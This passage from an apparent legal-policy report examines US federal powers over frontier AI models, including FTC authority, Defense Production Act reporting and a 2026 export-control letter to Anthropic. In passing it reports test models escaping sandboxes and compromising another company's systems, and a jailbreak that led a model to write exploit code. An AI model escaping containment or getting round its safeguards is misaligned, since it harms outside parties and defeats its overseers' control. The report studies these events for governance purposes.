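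Bullock and colleagues deliberately included some far-fetched candidates. For example, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president seize or shut down certain electronic devices in a national emergency, and those might include computers and servers. This power would not depend on a sale. They rated it unlikely to be used this way, and a president who used it to halt a training run would face an immediate court challenge.

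Courts have become less receptive to agencies' broad readings of statutes. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still learn from an agency's expertise, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

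A dispute over medical tests shows the effect. Many hospital laboratories design tests that they use only in-house. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that treated these tests as medical devices, to phase in the same oversight that applies to tests sold to others. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, relying on *Loper Bright* to hold that the tests were professional services rather than devices. The FDA did not appeal and withdrew the rule that September. The decision came from a single trial court and concerned medicine, but AI regulators could also face the question of how far a law written for manufactured products covers something that an organisation makes and uses itself.

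The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle. It requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case on power-plant emissions, but had applied the idea earlier. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), it rejected the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, nicotine. Congress gave the agency power over tobacco in 2009. The FDA would face the same objection if it claimed that every general-purpose model is a medical device because people ask it about their health.

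The most important recent ruling is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which six Supreme Court justices held on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things. President Trump had relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world.

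Those six justices disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine and said it has no exception for emergency laws. They gave weight to the fact that no president had used the act for tariffs in nearly fifty years. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because the ordinary meaning of the text led to the same result. An agency that strains a statute's text to regulate AI could therefore lose even before judges who dislike the doctrine. The law firm Venable expects the ruling to influence how lower courts treat claims of agency power (*Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026).

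The ruling left in place the powers that the 1977 act lists. A president can still investigate, block or prohibit certain transactions when a foreign country or national has an interest in the property involved. In 2024, Bullock and colleagues counted the act among the more promising authorities for AI, and it may remain useful against foreign buyers or investors. It is poorly suited to an American company that trains a model on its own computers for its own staff, because the act requires both a foreign interest in the property and a threat that comes largely from abroad.

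Courts have applied old statutes to newer technology. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), decided after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to some kits of parts for making guns at home. The government won because the act's text already covered some unfinished weapons, those that someone can readily convert into a working firearm, and seven justices agreed that at least some kits fit that description.

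The same approach helps agencies with some uses of AI but not others. Title VII does not mention software, but it plainly covers an employer that uses a model to reject applicants, because it forbids the discrimination whatever tool the employer uses. The EEOC can bring that case without stretching the statute. An agency that wanted to inspect a year of internal AI research would need statutory language covering the research itself, and neither civil-rights law nor the rules for devices and consumer products contain it.

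Defenders of these limits argue that unelected officials should not rely on an old statutory phrase to decide whether a new industry needs a licence. Critics, including Justice Kagan in her dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA*, answer that Congress legislates slowly and writes broad language so that agencies can deal with dangers it cannot foresee. Under either view, a modest demand for information under an explicit power to collect it has a better chance in court than a licensing system based on a general word such as "regulate".

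## The Federal Trade Commission and the training of models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest mandate of any federal consumer-protection agency, and it also enforces competition law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Section 5 covers most for-profit companies and, unlike the laws on credit, employment and medical devices, is not limited to one type of product or decision. That makes it an obvious law to consider for a model that nobody outside the developer has used.

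### Commerce and consumers

Until 1975, the FTC Act covered only practices "in commerce". In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the Supreme Court held that those words did not cover a candy maker's sales within Illinois. In 1975, Congress extended the act to practices "in or affecting commerce". A company that trains a frontier model buys chips and electricity, gathers data from around the world, and competes for staff and investment. It would struggle to argue that the training does not affect commerce, even if it never sells the model.

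The FTC must also show that the practice was deceptive or unfair, and both tests concern consumers. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

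A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. Under a definition Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, "substantial injury to consumers" that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC could not bring a section 5 charge against the imaginary developer that kept its model in-house for a year if the developer said nothing about the model and used it only to write code and run experiments on the company's own computers. The developer's work affected commerce, but it misled nobody and injured no consumer.

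The phrase "likely to cause" lets the FTC act before anyone is hurt. The agency might argue that a developer with weak security puts the public at risk from anyone who steals its model weights. It has brought many cases over weak data security, and a federal appeals court upheld that use of the unfairness power in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). In that case, however, hackers had already taken the card details of hundreds of thousands of hotel guests. Stolen weights would injure consumers only if someone then used the model for fraud or an attack, so the FTC would have to prove a longer chain of events, much of it still in the future.

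The FTC is also limited in what it can order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security programme, because the order did not name any specific act the company had to stop. An order to "develop AI safely" would have the same defect.

The people injured need not be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court upheld a finding against a company whose website let fraudsters create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. A model under internal test could therefore cause an injury that section 5 covers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). The FTC would still have to show that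 such an incident substantially injured consumers. It has treated small businesses as consumers in some cases, but a technology company with its own security staff is harder to classify as one.

If the FTC has reason to believe that a company is violating the act or is "about to violate" it, the agency can ask a federal court for an injunction, which could in principle halt internal use of a model. But the FTC would need evidence of deception or likely injury, and a test result showing that the model could do something dangerous would probably not be enough.

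### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has more power over training when a company has obtained its data unlawfully. It can seek a deletion order, which requires the company to destroy the data and the models trained on them.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, the feature was on by default for most users until April 2019, and they could not turn it off. The company also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face-recognition technology, some of which it used in services for other businesses. It kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

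The FTC charged Everalbum with deception. Under the settlement, the company had to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent. It also had to destroy any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

In the next case, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a company to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The government's 2022 complaint alleged that younger children could sign up by claiming to be at least 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 but kept their access. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty, and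 the settlement required them to delete the unlawfully collected data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. False matches led employees to follow customers, search them or call the police. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the FTC charged that this was unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as testing the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

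Everalbum and WW had to destroy models because of how they had obtained or used people's data, and Rite Aid because of how it had treated shoppers. None of these orders was based on what the models could do. A developer that obtained holiday photos by deceit therefore risks having to destroy a model that only sorts them. Even a model that can break into a bank's network is not at risk on this ground if its developer acquired the training data lawfully and has not used the model on anyone.

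However, the FTC can act before a model is released if the company collected or used the data unlawfully, because the violation occurs at the time of collection or misuse. A deletion order can cover an unreleased model. FTC staff have warned that the agency could act against companies that break promises not to train on customer data, according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

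If a developer broke that promise and mixed customers' conversations into the pretraining data for a frontier model, it would have no reliable way to remove their influence from the finished weights. An order like Everalbum's could require the developer to delete the entire model, even if the conversations made up a thousandth of the data.

A court might find an order to delete a model disproportionate. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could force them to delete one. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek an injunction in court does not let it obtain refunds for consumers. A developer contesting a deletion order would cite that ruling, although such an order is more like an ordinary injunction than a refund is.

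### Promises about testing and safeguards

A developer can also violate section 5 before release by making false public statements about how it tests or guards its models. The FTC (2025) reported in January 2025 that it had required companies to substantiate claims about AI safety. Such cases have usually concerned products on sale. In 2024, for example, the agency accused Evolv, which sells security scanners to schools, of overstating how well the scanners detected weapons. Applying section 5 to claims about models that nobody can buy would be a new step.

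In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House, one of which was to test their models internally and externally. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC could enforce these pledges, citing cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC judges a statement by the "net impression" it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording may protect a company less than its lawyers expect. Kelley Drye concedes that many of the 2023 pledges were vague or referred to future actions, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements.

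On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in which they made further promises about how they govern their models. They agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess those controls, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

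The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but he did not mention the FTC (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can still enforce commitments of this kind.

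A hypothetical case shows this theory's strengths and weaknesses. A developer's website states that no employee uses a new model until the company has tested it for dangerous cyber capabilities. A manager skips the test to meet a deadline, and an employee tells the FTC. The statement was specific, public and false, so the agency would have little trouble showing that it was likely to mislead.

Materiality would be harder to prove. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Banks and hospitals may also choose an AI supplier partly for its reputation for caution. But the developer could argue that someone who pays for a chatbot to draft letters does not care how the company's engineers handle a different, unreleased model. That argument would be much weaker if the unreleased model could read customers'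 conversations, because the broken promise would then concern the customers' own data.

Even if the FTC won, its remedies would be modest. It generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of section 5, though a developer that breaks a later order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. An order could forbid further misstatements and require outside assessments for years. But the developer could stop making the promise, tell customers it had done so, and continue the internal use.

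The theory also favours companies that stay silent, because a developer that publishes nothing about its safeguards has made no promises for the FTC to check. State laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks reduce that advantage. False statements to investors are a matter for securities law.

### Demanding reports without alleging a violation

Under section 6(b) of the act, the FTC can order a company to file "annual or special" reports or answer specific questions in writing about its business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC does not need to suspect a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency could demand such reports even out of "nothing more than official curiosity". But the subject must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.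 A company that refuses risks a court order and daily fines.

The FTC used this power on frontier developers in January 2024, when it sent orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, including oversight rights and decisions about new product releases. A company may make those decisions while a model is still in internal use.

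The staff report came out almost a year later, in January 2025. It described how the cloud companies had gained financial stakes, rights to be consulted and access to sensitive technical information. It also found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, found the report useful but objected to a section in which staff speculated about harm to competition.

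In an inquiry in September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measured and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. It asked about testing both before and after deployment. These products were already in public use, but the inquiry shows that the FTC can require a company to describe the tests it ran before release.

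An order about unreleased models could ask each frontier developer which models its staff use, when each use began and what permissions each model holds. It could also ask for results of dangerous-capability tests, records of incidents, and the names of the managers who approved internal use. The FTC would not first have to prove that a model exceeded a compute threshold, so it could avoid the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. Federal paperwork rules generally require White House approval before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions, but there are few enough frontier developers for the FTC to stay below that number.

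A developer might object that tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons concern national security rather than consumers or competition. The FTC could answer that safety affects the products the company will sell, or that internal use of a model may give one company a lead over its rivals. *Morton Salt* makes courts reluctant to refuse the FTC's demands for information, although a set of questions solely about weapons would be easier to challenge.

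Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require companies to submit reports and written answers. It does not clearly entitle the agency to run a model itself or obtain a copy of the weights, and it would not let the agency forbid internal use. The act also bars the agency from publishing trade secrets, so the public might see only a summary.

The FTC's past inquiries have also been slow. The partnership study took almost a year, while Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. The FTC could demand regular updates, but its staff are mostly lawyers and economists and would need technical help to interpret the test results. Bullock and colleagues similarly judged in 2024 that the government might use the FTC's consumer-protection powers to track the creation of models but was unlikely to use them to license it.

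### The present Commission

The current leadership began by narrowing the agency's approach to AI. In 2024 the FTC had settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and that the FTC should not penalise a developer because customers could misuse a general-purpose tool. The agency set aside the settlement order in late 2025, under his chairmanship. Zweifel-Keegan connects that decision with White House instructions to reconsider broad theories of enforcement. Ferguson's reasoning in *Rytr* implies that a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would not by itself be unfair.

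The FTC has continued to pursue deceptive claims about AI products. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, when the tool had been 53 percent accurate in tests on general text. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy on companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed aims. The proposal concerns the output that consumers receive, and the notice (FTC, 2026) applies to companies that "market" AI systems.

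On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. The investigation could reach internal testing. Walker reports that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also covered the nonprofit METR. Section 5 generally does not apply to genuine nonprofits, but the FTC can demand evidence from anyone who may hold it.

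On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. In each demand, which was more than 50 pages long, the agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The agency also planned to compel senior executives to testify. The demands are part of an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations rather than a general study under section 6(b). They are not findings that either company broke the law.

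Some of the incidents that concerned officials involved unreleased models that had broken into websites, so the FTC may learn much about internal testing. The request for marketing material fits a deception case because investigators can compare what the companies told customers with what their safeguards did. Incident records could also support an unfairness case if they show substantial injury to consumers.

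Ferguson does not want Congress to respond with new powers yet. He said in September that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law should come first, and he rejected the idea that an AI agent's autonomy excuses the company behind it. He has also accused AI companies of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted their sincerity because they were also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development. Without an exemption, competitors that agreed to delay training could face an antitrust case from the FTC, even though the agency has no general power to order a delay.

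## The reporting rule for training runs, 2023 to 2025

For about a year, the federal government required some AI developers to report on models they were still training. The requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It applied when a developer trained a model or even planned to, so a developer could have to report on a model that it never sold or showed to an outsider.

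### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

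The order set a provisional compute threshold of 10^26 operations to identify such models, which Commerce could change. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Companies had to report on their training, including plans for future runs and protection against spies and saboteurs. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Finally, they had to give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to describe any they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. A separate clause required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

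Section 4.2 did not require developers to run any of these tests, so a company that had never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to report.

Commerce had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described the programme as a survey that required companies to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials could not easily compare different developers' results. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues noted that the department had published almost nothing about the requirements beyond the order itself.

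### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for authority to require these reports. The Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president several powers over industry for national defence. The order did not specify which part of the Act applied. Bullock and colleagues concluded that it was section 705, because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording and because Raimondo had called the programme a survey.

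Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if the information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. The president can also require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. These powers cover a company even if it has not sold anything, broken a law or signed a government contract.

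The Act's definition of national defence widens this power. Congress has repeatedly expanded the definition, which now includes military production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. An official can therefore argue that a model able to attack or defend the electric grid falls within the Act's scope.

President Obama delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 executive order. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, has mostly used the power to survey industries that matter to defence. The department studied the American AI sector this way in 1994. In 2018 BIS assessed the supply chain of the C-17 military transport aircraft, and in 2022 the department completed a study of the information and communications technology industry.

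Section 705 has some safeguards for companies. Before beginning an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and establish that no responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish its information unless the president determines that secrecy would harm the national defence.

### The rule proposed in September 2024

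The first reports had come through a survey whose terms were not public. On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* proposed a permanent reporting system. It would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States.

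Two activities would have triggered a report: a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the acquisition or development of a computing cluster above a set size. The cluster had to have fast internal connections, of more than 300 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at full speed, would reach the training threshold in

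10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same run would take about 29 days. Reports on clusters would have given BIS a rough list of companies that could cross the training threshold within about a month, including any that had failed to report a run. A company could still have stayed off the list by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

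A covered company would have had to notify BIS in any quarter in which it carried out one of these activities or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. After a notification, the company would have had to report again in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to declare.

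The questions would have covered the order's three subjects and anything else that related to a model's safety and reliability or raised a national-security concern. Under that catch-all, BIS could have asked how a developer's own staff were using an unreleased model, although neither the order nor the proposed rule listed internal use as a separate subject.

BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is roughly 330 hours for each of 15 companies, a small burden for a business that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

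The penalties were also small. Under section 705, a person who wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A general sentencing statute raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000 for an offence of this grade. The prospect of prison might still have made an executive careful about signing a false report, and the government could have asked a court to order a company to comply.

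### What officials could have done with a report

If the rule had been in force, officials could have known about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026. The company would have had to notify BIS by 15 January if it was planning or carrying out the training run in late 2025 and the run exceeded 10^26 operations. Anthropic has since reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer operations than that.

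BIS might not have known what the model could do. Anthropic's security researchers did much of their work on its hacking abilities in March, and the next quarterly notification would have been due on 15 April, eight days after the public announcement. The proposed rule set no separate deadline for reporting incidents, so the company could have waited weeks before telling BIS that the model had escaped a sandbox. But an official who already knew of the model could have asked about it sooner, with a subpoena under section 705 if necessary.

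The rule would also have reduced the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because a developer above the threshold would have had to report without being asked.

But the rule gave BIS no power to forbid a training run, delay it or set conditions on it. A developer could have reported that its next model might help terrorists make a pathogen, answered all of BIS's questions truthfully and started training the next day. Officials could have warned other agencies, asked the company to wait or looked for another law to use.

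Title I of the same Act lets the president require companies to put certain contracts ahead of others. It also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Bullock and colleagues describe how a government could in theory use these powers as a partial licensing system. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or order other developers to put different work ahead of frontier models.

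They considered this unlikely and without precedent. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its power over contracts to speed up production of masks and ventilators, which is nearly the opposite of holding back a product. A company ordered to stop training would have had a strong argument that Congress never clearly authorised such an order.

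### The dispute over legality

Opposition to the reporting requirement began soon after Biden signed the order. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned whether the Act authorized the requirement. Twenty states, led by Utah, submitted critical comments in February 2024.

One objection, from a critic quoted in Politico, was that the Act was about production, "not restriction". Bullock and colleagues call this objection legally dubious. They argue that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as moulding its parts, and that the government has long used section 705 to ask about security. The 2018 study of the C-17 had more than ten pages on what suppliers spent on physical security and cybersecurity.

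The objection also mischaracterizes the rule, since a reporting requirement does not restrict training. It would have been much stronger against a rule that required permission to train. Critics could reply that reporting requirements are often the first step towards restrictions, but a court reviewing the rule would have had to judge the powers BIS was actually using.

A related argument was that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues answer that section 705 does not require one. At most, the information must be relevant to national defence as the Act defines it, and the government had already listed advanced and safe AI among the technologies that could matter to national security.

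Bullock and colleagues take the historical objection more seriously. Past surveys recorded the state of an industry at one time, while section 4.2 required information "on an ongoing basis" with no end date. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans in business. His statement does not bind courts, but Bullock and colleagues accept that Biden's use of the power was aggressive by historical standards and raised a real concern about executive overreach.

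The government has a fair argument from the text of section 705. The section covers "reports" and record-keeping as well as one-time inquiries, and a duty to keep records normally continues over time. The phrase "in his discretion" also helps the government, because it is the kind of express grant of discretion that *Loper Bright* still allows.

The government might have found it harder to show that it needed the reports to administer this particular Act. The Act deals with supplying the nation's defence, and a general wish to know whether AI is dangerous is not obviously part of that. BIS tried to connect the two by treating safety as a quality that defence customers need. According to Orrick's *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements Tracking the Development of Foundational AI Models* (2024), the bureau argued that the government must be ready to act to ensure that models are properly trained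 and reliable. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added resistance to cyberattacks and a limited risk of misuse, and called all of these imperative for national defence.

That reasoning works well for a model that the armed forces might buy or an enemy might steal. It is weaker for a question about whether a model deceives its developer's own staff, although an unreliable model would also be a poor military product. A court would probably have upheld most of the questions because Congress wrote section 705 broadly and the rule affected few companies.

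No court decided the matter. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and six months later the order was gone.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he told officials to review everything the government had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI development. The White House called Biden's requirements an unnecessary burden on innovation.

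BIS never issued a final version of its rule, so no company ever had to report under it. The revocation ended the instruction to collect more reports, but it did not address the information Commerce already held from the 2024 survey. Commerce has not published those reports, and what happened to them is not publicly known. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the year of reporting changed any decision by an official or a developer, so neither supporters nor critics can show whether the programme made anyone safer or slowed any company down.

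The programme ended so easily because it depended on a president's choice, as Congress had permitted the reports in 1950 but had not required them. A later president could also choose to bring them back without a new statute, because Trump's revocation did not change section 705. The government's main arrangements with developers since the revocation, CAISI's testing agreements and the review window in the June 2026 executive order, are voluntary.

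### The Act in December 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted only months. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950. A long renewal ended on 30 September 2025, and the main powers lapsed until November. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a further extension to 30 September 2026.

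The current extension, part of a stopgap spending law, moves the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, a day after the House passed it by 370 votes to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 5 December 2026, the Act was still in force, with six days left.

A longer renewal has support in the House. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. It would also limit a president's use of the Title I power over contracts to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, which would make it harder to use Title I as a licensing system for AI. As of August, the Senate had no companion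 bill.

If Congress missed the December deadline, it would be unclear whether section 705 still applied. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire, and section 705 is not one of them. But section 705 itself authorizes the president to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company that received a demand for information during a lapse could argue that little of the Act remained to be administered.

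The Trump administration readily uses the Act for other purposes. In October 2026 it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which funds industrial capacity, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In November the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations on obstacles to 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America. BIS, which once collected reports on training runs, therefore still has the staff to survey industry and still conducts such surveys.

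At least one senior official has threatened to use the Act on an AI developer for a purpose other than learning about its models. In late February 2026, during the contract dispute over military use of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the aim was to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. He also pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by threatening to label Anthropic a security risk while treating its model as essential to national security. The Pentagon eventually applied the label and did not invoke the Act.

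Under current regulations, a company can refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. It is unclear whether the Act itself would let a president override such a refusal, a question Bullock and colleagues noted in 2024. If the threat had been carried out, Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a version of Claude without its usual limits.

That week, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. Section 705 was in force, and the government could have used it to demand the company's test results. No official appears to have proposed doing so at the time, or reviving the 2024 reports since.

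Section 708, one of the provisions that do not expire, could help developers slow down together. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies in the interest of national defence, and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, or to agree on a pause or a set pace for larger training runs. Such an agreement may need only the president's approval, rather than a new antitrust exemption from Congress. Section 708 would not let the president impose a pause on a developer that refused to join.

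## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that had collected the reports on training runs, also licenses exports of American technology with both civilian and military uses. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. The company had released both models three days earlier, but the letter also covered Anthropic's own employees who were foreign nationals. Commerce might therefore be able to use the same power on a model that nobody outside the developer has seen.

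### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer and the government would determine together whether a model still under development was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The government would also help choose those partners.

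The framework would apply to some models before release, but it counted the 30 days back from a planned release, so a developer that meant to keep a model in-house for a year would have no date to count from. Section 3(c) of the order, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes, also states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

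On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had also approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

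Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They essentially asked the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives two conflicting accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Commerce published no technical evaluation with its letter, so outsiders could compare Anthropic's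 tests only with officials' descriptions.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required a licence for any export of the two models, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict.

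### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

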